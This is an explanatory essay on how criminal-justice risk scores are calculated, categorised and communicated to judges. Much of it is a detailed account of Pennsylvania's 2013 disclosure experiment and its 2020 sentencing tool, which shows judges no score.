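# Explaining risk scores to judges and other officials: showing the method or giving a risk category

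## How a risk score is made and what there is to explain

A risk score is a number that a court or agency computes from facts about a person to rank or estimate the chance of a stated outcome, such as rearrest within three years or a missed court date. A risk assessment tool produces the score. "Tool" here means the whole instrument: the facts that go in, their weights, the score, and the page or screen that an official reads. That page or screen may show the score, a risk category such as "moderate", a recommended action, or some mixture of these.

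Some of the Pennsylvania judges whom Dasha Pruss interviewed for a 2023 study wanted to know how a risk score was calculated ("Show me the math"), while others wanted a plain "high, moderate, or low".

In the United States, officials use risk scores at most stages of a criminal case. Judges see them soon after an arrest, when they decide on bail or release. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the number of defendants assessed before trial at more than one million a year. In some states judges see scores again at sentencing, often in the presentence report, which describes a convicted person's history and circumstances. Parole boards consult them before releasing prisoners. Probation and parole departments use them to decide how closely to supervise someone, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*. The First Step Act, a federal sentencing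 reform, relies on risk assessments to allocate prison programmes and determine release, according to *Judging Risk*. Outside the criminal courts, some child protection agencies score incoming reports for the staff who decide whether to investigate a family.

Most risk scores are sums, although people often call the tools that produce them algorithms or AI, which suggests something more elaborate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in courts in *Man and Machine* and could identify only one working tool that uses advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The rest appear to use older statistical methods that fit on a single sheet of paper.

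### A points tool from start to finish

The Bureau of Justice Assistance illustrates the process with a fictitious tool. It has four items, each worth 0 to 2 points, and more points mean a greater likelihood of reoffending. The example below uses the Bureau's items and point range, with invented answers.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at sentencing | 40 or over | 25 to 39 | Under 25 |
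| Prior juvenile commitments | None | One | Two or more |
| Employment | Full-time | Part-time | None |
| Support from family or friends | Strong | Some | None |

A 24-year-old with one juvenile commitment, no job and some family support scores 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6.

Developers usually start from records of past cases to decide how many points a factor such as joblessness should earn. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* describes these records as much like a spreadsheet, with one row per person, columns for the facts known at the time, and a final column for whether the outcome followed. A statistical procedure, commonly logistic regression, then finds the weights that best reproduce the final column. These weights are decimals, which developers often round to small whole numbers. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes criminologists who defend rounding as easier to implement and more transparent,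 and a medical team who concede that it loses some precision. The result can be even shorter than the Bureau's example. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) reports a table of three questions fitted to records from Broward County, Florida. It gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. A formula turns the total into a probability of reoffending within two years.

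By itself, a total of 6 in the Bureau's tool shows only that a person scored higher than someone with a 5. To interpret it, the developer scores a group of people from past cases on the same items and calculates the outcome rate for each total, which is the share of people with that total who went on to reoffend. Checking scores against what later happened is called validation. In the Bureau's example, 60% of the people who scored 6 in the validation study had reoffended.

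The last step is to group the scores into risk categories. The Bureau suggests 0–2 for low risk, 3–5 for moderate and 6–8 for high. The table below uses 100 hypothetical past people at each score. The 60% at a score of 6 and the 80% average for a high-risk group come from the Bureau, and all the other figures are invented.

| Total | Reoffended, out of 100 | Category | Average for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
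| 0 | 4 | Low | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | Low | 11% |
| 2 | 19 | Low | 11% |
| 3 | 24 | Moderate | 38% |
| 4 | 36 | Moderate | 38% |
| 5 | 54 | Moderate | 38% |
| 6 | 60 | High | 80% |
| 7 | 85 | High | 80% |
| 8 | 95 | High | 80% |

### Four different explanations

A judge with the 24-year-old's file could want any of four things explained, and each needs its own answer: how the score is calculated, what outcome rate a score of 6 corresponds to, where the cut-offs lie and why, and how uncertain the estimate is.

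Method disclosure means telling the official which facts a tool uses, how much weight each fact gets and how the developer arrived at the weights. A judge with this information can see that unemployment added two of the six points, and can ask whether the person has found work since. But a judge who knew every weight in the first table would still need the count of past cases to know whether a score of 6 goes with a reoffending rate of 60% or 6%.

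Disclosure shows how much discretion went into the score. In *Forks Over Knives*, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) argue that developers make many choices that are equally easy to justify but give the same person different scores. In their example, the Iowa case *State v. Gordon*, the presentence report classed Gordon as high risk for sexual reoffending on a tool with three categories, while a second tool, with five categories, put him at average risk. From the labels alone, the court could not tell whether the tools' estimates of his risk differed or only the wording did.

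To use the outcome rate, an official needs to know which outcome it counts, over what period, and among whom. The 60% would describe a very different person if it counted any arrest within five years than if it counted violent felonies within six months. Many tools count rearrest, and The Appeal objects that arrests reflect police conduct as well as the conduct of the person scored.

### What grouping loses

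If the 24-year-old's sentencing is delayed by a few weeks, until after their twenty-fifth birthday, the age item earns one point, the total drops to 5, and the label changes from high to moderate. Among past people with the old and new totals, the rates were 60% and 54%, a difference of 6 percentage points. An official who sees only the labels and knows the average rate for each will believe the rates are 80% and 38%, a difference of 42 points.

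A category can also make people with very different risks look alike. Someone who scores 3 and someone who scores 5 are both "moderate", though 24% of the first group reoffended and 54% of the second. That gap of 30 percentage points is five times as wide as the one between the two nearly identical people.

The Bureau's own explanation shows how easily this goes wrong. It gives a 60% reoffending rate for the person who scored 6, but later places the same person in a high-risk group and gives that group's members an 80% chance of reoffending. Both figures can be true of the groups they describe, but 60% is the better estimate for this person because it uses more of the information the tool recorded.

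Labels also make the steps between risk categories look even. In Riverside County, California, Community Resources for Justice's *Riverside Pretrial Assistance to California* (2017) redrew the cut-offs of a pretrial tool to separate the groups more clearly. Failure rates on release were then 11.6% for low risk, 29.2% for moderate and 38% for high, so the step from low to moderate was twice as large as the step from moderate to high.

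### Relative and absolute categories

A risk category can be absolute or relative. An absolute category stands for a range of outcome rates. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) gives an example in which risk is low below 30%, medium from 30% to just under 60%, and high from 60% up, though it notes that users pick such thresholds arbitrarily. Riverside's high-risk group, at 38%, would be medium on that scale. A relative category shows only where a person ranks among others, so the people in the top fifth could have a failure rate of 90% or 9%.

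Readers tend to mistake relative risk categories for absolute ones. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4*, part of a set of standards for these tools, describes the natural guess that a five-level scale divides the whole range equally, so that level one means a risk of 0 to 20%, level two 21 to 40%, and so on up to near-certainty at level five. Federal courts use a five-level pretrial tool. Of the defendants at its highest level, 35% failed in at least one of the ways the tool counts, including missing court and being rearrested. The separate rates of missed court dates and rearrest were within the 0 to 20% range at every level.

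A judge who guesses that five risk levels divide the range from 0 to 100% evenly will usually be wrong, because actual rearrest rates are too low. If each level held the same number of people and had the lowest rate the guess allows (0, 21, 41, 61 and 81%), the average would already be about 41%. Pollanen puts the usual rate of any rearrest before trial at 20 to 30%, and of rearrest for a violent felony at 2 to 5%. If the overall rate were 15%, five equal groups might have rates of 4, 8, 13, 20 and 30% (invented figures that average 15%). A person at level two would then have an 8% chance of rearrest, and a judge who assumed 21 to 40% would overestimate the risk by a factor of at least two and a half.

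Some numbered risk levels do not run strictly from lower to higher risk. California's parole regulations, reprinted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), use 1 for low risk, 2 for moderate risk, and 3, 4 and 5 for high risk of a drug, property and violent offence respectively. A 5 therefore differs from a 3 in the kind of crime expected and does not mean a greater chance of arrest.

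Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues (2017), in *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System*, tried to standardize the vocabulary by proposing five levels for use across tools. According to *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication*, evidence is still needed on whether a given level means the same thing across tools, because the tools differ so much in content.

### The value judgment in a cut-off

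Counting past cases cannot show where the "high" risk category should begin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call that choice normative, and some simple algebra shows what kind of norm it involves.

Suppose an official must either act (detain someone, say) or not. Acting needlessly, on a person who would have stayed out of trouble, costs A. Failing to act on a person who then reoffends costs B. Right decisions cost nothing. If the probability of reoffending is p, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. The expected cost of not acting is pB. Acting is the cheaper course when (1 − p)A is less than pB, which rearranges to

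p > A / (A + B).

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, derives a more general version that assigns a value to each of the four possible results. It reduces to this one when A and B are the losses from the two kinds of error.

If a missed reoffence is three times as bad as a needless detention, A is 1, B is 3, and the threshold is 1/4. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) works out the same threshold. In the invented table, the official then acts on everyone who scores 4 or more. If a needless detention is three times as bad, A is 3, B is 1, and the threshold rises to 3/4, so the official acts only on people who score 7 or 8. The 24-year-old with a 60% rate is detained under the first ratio and released under the second.

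For comparison, federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" before a judge detains a defendant as dangerous. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges equated that phrase with a probability of about 75% on average, but offers this only as an analogy because courts do not usually state dangerousness as a probability.

The same formula can be used to work out from a threshold how the two kinds of error are being weighed. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) observes that the common default threshold of 50% treats both errors as equally bad. If an agency detains everyone in the Bureau's high category, its threshold falls between a 54% rate and a 60% rate, which implies that a needless detention is somewhere between 1.2 and 1.5 times as bad as a missed reoffence. Perhaps nobody at the agency believes that. The Bureau advises considering resources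 when setting cut-offs, because a "high" group too large to supervise doesn't help an agency decide whom to supervise. That is sensible management, but it means a budget cut can move a person from high to moderate.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the formula. Long points out that needless detention arguably violates a person's rights, and it is unclear how rights should enter a sum of costs. The two errors also harm different people, defendants and their families in one case and possible victims in the other. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds that an ordinary risk score estimates what happens if nobody intervenes, while the formula assumes that intervening works. Some people would reoffend whatever the judge did. If the action prevents only half of the reoffences, and costs A whenever it changes nothing, the threshold doubles, from 25% to 50% in the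 first example. A judge deciding on bail would need to know what bail changes, which a risk score does not measure.

### How sure the estimate is

The 60% reoffending rate for a score of 6 is itself an estimate, based on 100 people in the invented table. By the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70%. For a score of 5 the range is 44 to 64%. The two ranges mostly overlap, so the data are weak evidence that a 6 is riskier than a 5, and weaker evidence that the two scores deserve different labels. With 1,000 people at a score of 6, the range would narrow to 57 to 63%. More data would not remove the uncertainty about each person, though. Even if the rate is exactly 60%, 40 of every 100 people with that score will not reoffend, and the tool cannot identify which ones.

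This second uncertainty becomes severe for rare outcomes. Pollanen examined the violence scores that COMPAS, a commercial tool, gave to defendants in Broward County. The tool flagged 39.6% of those who went on to a violent offence and 9.2% of those who did not. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 defendants will be rearrested for violence, the tool would flag about 12 of the 30 and about 89 of the other 970. The "high risk" label would then be correct for roughly 12% of the people who received it. In Broward, with a broader definition of violence and a base rate of 17.3%, the figure was 47%. Pollanen proposes printing this kind of information on the report that the judge receives, in words such as "correct approximately 1 in 9 times".

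Validation studies mostly report how well a tool ranks people by risk, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Calibration is more useful to a judge interpreting a single score, because it measures whether people given a 10% chance of reoffending do reoffend about 10% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that very few studies report it.

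### The case for categories

Agencies use categories for speed and consistency. An official with a long list of cases can act on "moderate" at once. Categories also limit the number of rows needed in a decision matrix, a locally agreed table that turns scores into recommended actions. If ten judges each receive "54%" and choose their own cut-offs, one may release a defendant whom another would jail. A common cut-off applies the same standard in every courtroom, and the public can debate where it should be set. The Bureau claims more broadly that risk assessment as a whole makes decisions more consistent and easier to defend, and Greene and colleagues report a similar hope that like offenders will receive like sentences.

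The argument that risk categories make decisions more consistent is weaker when officials receive only a label, because they interpret the same label differently. It is stronger when the category comes with a prescribed action, though then the value judgment in the cut-off governs every case.

When a tool cannot reliably distinguish a 5 from a 6, printing 54% and 60% suggests more precision than the data support. A broad category avoids this problem, but so does a range for each score, such as "Between 50 and 70 in 100 people with this score reoffended." The range has no fixed cutoff between categories, so it barely changes when a person turns a year older.

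## Pennsylvania in 2013: an experiment on how much of the scale to show

In 2010 Pennsylvania passed Act 95, which required the state's Commission on Sentencing to adopt a risk assessment tool for judges. The Commission's researchers built a draft tool and then had to decide how much of it to print on the page a judge would read. In the summer of 2013 they and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University ran an experiment on that question. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

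Like the Bureau of Justice Assistance's example, the draft tool added up points. It scored eight facts, for a total from 0 to 14. The researchers derived the points from half of a group of people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 for offences in the middle range of seriousness, then validated the tool on the other half and on people sentenced in 2007 and 2008. The tool predicted arrest for any crime within three years of release, or of sentencing for people on probation. The table shows the whole scale and the points for a sample offender from the survey.

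| Fact | Possible points | Sample offender |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female 0, male 1 | 1 |
| Age | 50 or over 0, 30–49 1, 24–29 2, under 24 3 | 1 |
| County | Rural 0, semi-urban 1, urban 2 | 1 |
| Prior adult arrests | None 0, one 1, 2–4 2, 5–12 3, 13 or more 4 | 4 |
| Any earlier arrest for a property offence | Yes 1, no 0 | 1 |
| Any earlier arrest for a drug offence | Yes 1, no 0 | 1 |
| Now convicted of a property offence | Yes 1, no 0 | 1 |
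| Seriousness of the current offence | Less serious 1, more serious 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0–14 | 10 |

### What the respondents saw

The Commission emailed 1,000 people who worked in the criminal courts of four counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, where Pittsburgh is. Of the 962 whose addresses worked, 200 completed the survey: 73 probation officers, 57 prosecutors, 30 public defenders, 24 judges and 16 people in other jobs.

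Each respondent read one-page summaries of six real cases (two burglaries, two thefts and two drug deliveries), which the researchers had condensed from presentence reports. After each summary, the respondent estimated the offender's chance of being arrested within three years by picking one of ten bands (under 10%, 10 to 20%, and so on). The next page showed the offender's risk score and the outcome rate for every score on the scale. The respondent then estimated the chance again and chose a sentence.

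The researchers varied how much of the method appeared on that second page. One group saw only the total, and another saw the total and the points the offender had received on each factor. A third saw the full scale, with the possible points listed beside the actual ones. Within each group, about half the respondents saw the outcome rates as a bar graph and half as a table, with the offender's score highlighted. The rates ran from 12% for scores of 0 to 2 to 80% for scores of 12 to 14. Every version also included the Commission's view that scores of 0 to 4 were low risk.

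The experiment therefore tests method disclosure, because the method was the only content that differed between groups. It cannot show how officials respond to a bare label, since everyone saw outcome rates and nobody saw only a category. (Later experiments with jurors, judges and probation officers compared labels with percentages.)

### How far the estimates moved

The table below gives the average estimates before and after respondents saw the risk information, and the share who then chose a prison sentence.

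| Case | Score | Outcome rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | Chose prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 10 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 78% |
| Burglary 2 | 7 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 53% |
| Theft 1 | 4 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% | 28% |
| Theft 2 | 10 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 76% |
| Drug delivery 1 | 5 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 34% |
| Drug delivery 2 | 4 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% | 29% |

In four of the cases, the average estimate fell towards the outcome rate by more than chance would explain. It rose very slightly in the two cases with a score of 10, which could easily be chance. Averaged over all six cases, the risk information lowered respondents' estimates from 59.6% to 56.3%, a little under a quarter of the way to the average outcome rate of 45%.

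Respondents changed 521 of their 1,164 estimates, or 45%. About one in eight changed none, and only 6% changed all six. These counts exclude changes within a band, such as from 61% to 69%.

Estimates changed most in the second drug case. Of the 196 respondents who gave both estimates, 123 changed theirs, and the average fell by 13.6 points. But respondents still put the chance of rearrest at about 50%, although they had just read that 26% of people with this score were rearrested and that the Commission called the score low risk. In the first theft case, which had the same score and outcome rate, their final estimate was 31%.

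They may have had good reasons for treating the two men or women differently, because the summaries described employment, mental health, and drug and alcohol history, which the tool did not count. Ruback and colleagues do not report whether the six offenders were rearrested, so moving closer to the outcome rate did not necessarily mean being more accurate. The six cases were also unusual in having presentence reports, which Pennsylvania courts order in only about a quarter of criminal cases.

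Ruback and colleagues had expected a stronger effect, given the common fear that a scientific-looking number would outweigh everything else in the file. They suggest four reasons why the effect was weak. Respondents may not have taken a simulation seriously. They may have misunderstood the numbers, though this is unlikely because their estimates mostly moved in the right direction. They may have trusted their own expertise and seen these cases as exceptions to the statistics. Or they may have thought the score added nothing, because the summary already contained every fact used to calculate it. The design may also have contributed, because people who have just committed to an estimate can be reluctant to revise it a minute later. A judge in court does not normally write down an estimate before seeing the score.

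The sentencing answers are harder to interpret because every respondent saw a risk score before choosing a sentence, which leaves no baseline for comparison. Some critics fear that risk scores lead to harsher punishment, and Ruback and colleagues offer tentative evidence against this. All six offenders had actually gone to state prison, but the share of respondents who chose prison ranged from 28% to 78%. That share rose with the score, from 28% and 29% at a score of 4 to 76% and 78% at a score of 10. However, a long criminal record raises both the score and the usual sentence, so the same pattern might well have appeared without the scores.

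### Whether seeing the method mattered

How much of the scale people saw had no detectable effect on their estimates, which were much the same whether they saw the full scale or only a total.

Ruback and colleagues acknowledge that low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real difference, could explain this result. Their published test results allow a rough estimate of the problem. Each of the three groups had about 65 people. In the second burglary and first theft cases, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the average changes in two groups had to differ by about 5 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the average change in those cases was only 2.5 and 3.5 points, so the experiment would probably have missed the effect even if the full scale had moved people twice as far as the bare score did. The second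 drug case was a better test. The average change was 13.6 points and the difference needed was about 8, so the study had a fair chance of detecting a doubling. Overall, the study is decent evidence against a very large effect of disclosing the method, but weak evidence against a modest one.

The contrast between the groups was also smaller than it looks. The recruitment email named all eight factors and said that they came from a study of over 18,000 offenders, so even the people who later saw only a total had been told what went into it. Of the 200 participants, 34 had also attended an earlier session about the scale. The case summary gave everyone the offender's age, record and offence. The full scale mainly added the weights, such as four points for 13 prior arrests, or one point more for a less serious offence than for a serious one. The experiment did not test how judges respond to a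 score when they don't have the facts behind it, or when they have never heard which facts the tool uses.

The choice between a graph and a table made little difference either. Ruback and colleagues found an effect only in the burglary cases, where people who saw the graph gave estimates about 3 points higher in one case and about 3 points lower in the other. These averages combine estimates made before and after respondents saw the risk information, so it is doubtful that the graph caused the difference. *Judging Risk* calls the research on graphs and charts in criminal justice inconclusive. Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, found that visual aids did not change how risky former jurors thought a person was.

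### An earlier study in which listing the factors did matter

Scurich, Monahan and John (2012), in *Innumeracy and Unpacking*, had reached a different result with members of the public. They studied when people act as though a rate observed in a group does not apply to any particular member of it, which is an old objection to risk scores. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether the objection is sound.

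Their participants, all eligible for jury service, decided whether to commit a person to psychiatric care involuntarily. Each participant received a statistical estimate of the person's risk of violence. The researchers varied whether they "unpacked" the estimate by listing the risk factors behind it, and how many factors they listed, for example six or three. A longer list made participants more likely to use the estimate in their decision and made the group's rate of violence seem more relevant to the person they were judging.

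The researchers then divided the participants by how good they said they were with numbers. Unpacking made a difference only to those who rated themselves poorly. This matters for the design of tools because low numeracy is common. According to the same paper, almost half the population has trouble with tasks as simple as working out a price per ounce in a shop.

Several explanations could reconcile this with the Pennsylvania result. The Pennsylvania respondents were professionals who handle criminal records every day, and a list of prior arrests may help them less than it would help a juror. The two studies also measured different things. A participant can become more willing to act on an estimate without changing any percentage. The Pennsylvania survey had no group that chose sentences without a score, so it could not directly measure how much weight respondents gave the score in sentencing.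 Finally, Ruback and colleagues do not report results by numeracy. If the full scale helped only the less numerate probation officers and lawyers, averaging across all respondents could have hidden the effect.

Whether the effect on jurors was good is also debatable. Listing six factors instead of three does not make the same estimate more accurate. Someone who finds the longer list more convincing may understand better where the number comes from, or may just be impressed by the detail. An agency that discloses its method to win officials over should want to know which happened, but the 2012 experiment does not show this.

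A direct replication would help, but none is apparent. Scurich's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists more than 60 later journal articles, none with a title that indicates a direct replication.

### What the respondents preferred

At the end of the Pennsylvania survey, respondents looked at all six versions of the page and ranked them. They also rated each version from 1 to 5 on how satisfied they were with its level of detail and how easy it was to understand. In the table, higher numbers are better in every column, and a rank of 6 would mean everyone put that version first.

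| Version | Mean rank | Satisfaction | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale, graph | 4.88 | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Full scale, table | 4.46 | 3.54 | 3.71 |
| Earned points, graph | 3.69 | 2.98 | 3.44 |
| Earned points, table | 3.26 | 3.13 | 3.47 |
| Score alone, graph | 2.68 | 2.48 | 2.96 |
| Score alone, table | 2.35 | 2.55 | 3.10 |

Respondents clearly and consistently preferred to see more of the method. They also rated the longest version easiest to understand, which goes against the worry that a full scale would confuse people. But these ratings are respondents' own impressions, and the survey did not test whether they could read the scale correctly. Their preference for graphs is less certain, because they ranked the graph above the table but said they were slightly more satisfied with the table when the page also showed points.

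The survey probably overstates how much detail officials want, for two reasons. First, respondents compared the versions side by side, which makes a page with only a total look incomplete. Second, the response rate was 21%, and people willing to spend 35 minutes on a survey about risk scores may well like numbers more than the colleagues who ignored the email or the 46 who started but didn't finish. Judges responded at a higher rate (38%) than prosecutors (13%), but they made up only 24 of the 200 respondents, and the published ratings do not separate them from everyone else.

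The six choices also did not include a page with only a risk category. The Pennsylvania rankings are therefore compatible with *Judging Risk*, which reports that judges and other officials in the criminal courts tend to prefer categories such as low, moderate and high.

The officials wanted the full method, although seeing it did not detectably change their estimates. They could reasonably want it for other purposes, such as checking for errors. Suppose the sample offender's lawyer notices that one of the 13 prior arrests belongs to someone else. With 12 arrests, the man gets three points instead of four, his total drops from 10 to 9, and the outcome rate falls from 69% to 61%. A lawyer who saw only the total could not tell that the thirteenth arrest had added a point.

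The full scale also lets people object to the tool itself. With the same record, the same man would have scored 11 in an urban county and 9 in a rural one, with outcome rates of 73% and 61%. About six months after the survey, the researchers took the results to focus groups of 15 to 20 people in each of the four counties. All four groups agreed that the full scale should appear on the page, but they also worried that bias might be built into it, for example if police arrest some groups more readily than others. Most participants wanted judges to treat the score as just another piece of information. They did not want it built into the sentencing guidelines or used as a formal reason for a longer or shorter sentence.

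The Commission removed county from the scale after the study. The tool it eventually adopted showed judges no score at all.

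## Pennsylvania from 2020: a sentencing tool that showed judges no score

The officials in the 2013 survey ranked the page showing the full scale highest. Between then and July 2020, when the tool took effect, the Commission on Sentencing published five proposals and scheduled 19 public hearings. Critics objected to the risk labels, and in response the Commission removed the labels and everything printed beside them from the judge's page. The tool gives judges a short notation on a form they already receive at sentencing, without a scale, total or risk category.

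### Five proposals

Act 95 of 2010 required a tool to help judges choose a sentence. The tool could estimate the relative risk that someone would reoffend, identify cases that needed a fuller assessment, or help identify people for alternative sentences such as boot camp or drug treatment. A tool can recommend a fuller assessment without showing the judge a risk estimate, and the Commission eventually took this approach after starting with estimates.

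The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published a preliminary version of its risk assessment instrument in April 2015 and held three hearings. It held five more after publishing the second version in *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017). The outcome rates in that version were based on arrests, and the Commission was already reworking the data to exclude arrests that a lower court had dismissed.

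The third version, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), would have given judges a risk summary before sentencing, at first only in certain felony cases. It would also have required judges to state the person's risk category in open court, although the Commission did not intend the category to count for or against anyone.

That version had ten scales. Nine predicted any rearrest or return to prison, with a separate scale for each level of offence seriousness. On these scales, "high" meant a score more than one standard deviation above the average for offences of similar seriousness, and "low" meant more than one below it. The tenth scale predicted rearrest for a crime against a person, such as assault. The Commission found it too inaccurate to label anyone high risk, but reported 96% accuracy for the people it labelled low risk.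 That is only seven points better than predicting that nobody would have such a rearrest, which would have been right 89% of the time because only 11% of all offenders had one.

Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile. Goldrosen and Strange studied this testimony in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) and found concerns about procedural fairness, racial bias, gender discrimination and due process. According to the Commission's summary in the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, critics distrusted the data, feared that judges would punish people more severely for being labeled "high risk", and thought it improper to give a judge a prediction without any information on what treatment or support the person needed.

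After objections to the data, the Commission removed county from the tool, which many commenters saw as a stand-in for race, and replaced rearrest with reconviction. It kept gender. In its records, 35% of men and 26% of women had reoffended, and removing gender would have raised the share of women in the high-risk category from 7.9% to 14%.

Objections to the labels changed what the judge would see. The Pennsylvania Bar Association's House of Delegates voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the tool, but also suggested a way to salvage it. If the aim was to get judges better presentence reports, the association argued, the tool could trigger a report without showing the judge the risk assessment. Judges might still guess whether a defendant had scored high or low, but withholding the number would harm defendants less.

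The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing accepted this idea in the fifth version of its proposal, *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019). It described its earlier approach as "complete transparency" and said it had voted to "eliminate the dissemination of information related to risk". The summary it abandoned would have listed the factors behind the person's score, the outcome rate for every score, the risk categories and the tool's accuracy.

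| Version | What the judge would see |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | A full risk summary with the category, which the judge must state in court |
| November 2018 | A full risk summary with the category |
| July 2019 | "RNR Report Recommended" for both low and high risk, with no score or category |
| Adopted, September 2019 | "Additional Information Recommended" for both low and high risk, with no score or category |

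(An RNR report covers a person's risk, their needs, such as drug treatment, and the kinds of programme they are likely to respond to.)

### The dispute over accuracy

The fifth version was also a response to a review by master's students at Carnegie Mellon University. The students found that 48% of the people the general scale predicted would reoffend did not, while 16% of those it predicted would not reoffend did. They recommended using the scale only to identify low-risk people.

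The Commission replied that the tool had placed 77% of the people who reoffended in the high-risk group. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things, but the students' figure is the relevant one, since a judge at sentencing knows the label and not whether the person will reoffend. However, neither figure describes the small group that the proposal called high risk. The Commission's table divides 45,852 people into two nearly equal halves by score. In the higher-scoring half, 52% reoffended, compared with 15% in the lower-scoring half. People at the very top of the scale presumably reoffended more often than the higher-scoring half as a whole.

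The students also recommended raising the cut-off for high risk from 10 points to 12, and the Commission reluctantly agreed. It had set the earlier cut-offs one standard deviation from the mean, partly to avoid a "political/unsystematic" choice about how many false alarms to accept for each missed reoffender, although a cut-off based on a standard deviation implies such a choice too. The timing of the change was also odd, because it shrank the high-risk group from about 16% of offenders to under 5% just as the Commission was removing the label that made a false alarm so harmful. If a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary report, there is a good case for a lower cut-off, and the Commission had made much the same argument before it agreed to the higher one.

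Some critics were still not satisfied. The AI Now Institute, a research group that had filed comments twice in 2018, responded again in August 2019 with *Revisions to the Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument*. After three more hearings, the Commission adopted the tool by 7 votes to 2. WESA reported in *New Risk-Analysis Approved For Use By Pennsylvania Judges* that critics feared the tool relied on discriminatory data and could increase the number of people in prison. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organizer who had campaigned against the tool, said the final version would be "considerably less damaging" than earlier ones.

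### How the adopted tool works

The Commission's software calculates the score automatically when court staff prepare the sentencing guideline form. It adds points for age, sex, the number and type of prior convictions, the type of current offence, multiple current convictions and any juvenile record, for a total between 0 and 18. The Commission derived the points from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, according to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*. The score estimates the risk that a person will be arrested within three years of sentencing or release from custody and convicted as a result.

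| Score | Category | Share of offenders | Notation on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | 18% | Additional Information |
| 5–11 | Typical | 78% | NA |
| 12–18 | High | 4% | Additional Information |

Anyone under 21 gets 5 points for age, and anyone over 49 gets none. Men get 1 point and women get none. The example below scores two men on the scale, using invented points for their records and offences.

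| Person | Age | Sex | Record and offence | Total | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | NA |
| Same man, one more point for his record | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 | Additional Information |
| Man of 50 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Additional Information |
| Same man, one more point for his record | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | NA |

An extra point makes the notation appear on the younger man's form and disappear from the older man's. The form does not show the judge that either change reflects a change in risk. The younger man at 11 points and the older man at 5 both get "NA", although they are at opposite ends of the typical range. And because 5 points is enough for the typical category, nobody under 21 can be classed as low risk, even for a first minor offence. The form does not show this either, though a judge might want to know it and might disagree with it.

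The notation is a recommendation to seek more information, usually by ordering a presentence report. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, the judge need not order more information, but must consider any that arrives and record whether they considered it. The Commission hoped judges would use the reports to find people suited to alternative sentences. It "expressly disavows" using the tool to increase punishment.

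### What the notation gives away

The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* rules out giving the judge any information on the risk category, but in practice judges can still infer something about it from the notation. Anyone who knows the rule can tell from "NA" that the person is in the typical category. With "Additional Information", the judge can often work out the category from the rest of the file, because a 55-year-old with no record is not going to be high risk and a 19-year-old cannot be low risk.

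A judge who knows only that the notation comes from a risk tool could easily mistake a low-risk defendant for a dangerous one. One judge told Dasha Pruss, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, that the words might raise "some concern about how dangerous the defendant is". By the Commission's figures, 18% of offenders are low risk and 4% are high risk, so about 82% of the people with the notation are low risk.

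Hiding the categories also affected low-risk defendants. For every high-risk person whom the change protected from a damaging label, four or five low-risk people lost a label that might have helped them. Whether that was a good trade depends on how strongly judges react to each label. In its findings in the Pennsylvania Code, the Commission cites research that judges tend to overestimate risk at sentencing, and that professional judgment combined with statistical information is more accurate than either alone. This research is a reason to show judges the estimate, but the adopted form gives them no statistical information.

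### Interviews with 15 judges

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed judges to learn what they did with the new notation. She invited 86 criminal court judges in five counties by email, post and telephone, and asked participants to suggest others. Fifteen took part, a response rate of 17%. The interviews lasted from half an hour to two hours. She also spoke to three probation officers and four current or former Commission staff.

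Two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a community group, helped shape the questions, and Pruss discloses that she regularly contributes to campaigns against this kind of technology. Readers may want to discount her conclusion that such tools should be abolished. Her finding that judges ignored this one is harder to attribute to her views, because judges who strongly favoured risk assessment told her the same thing.

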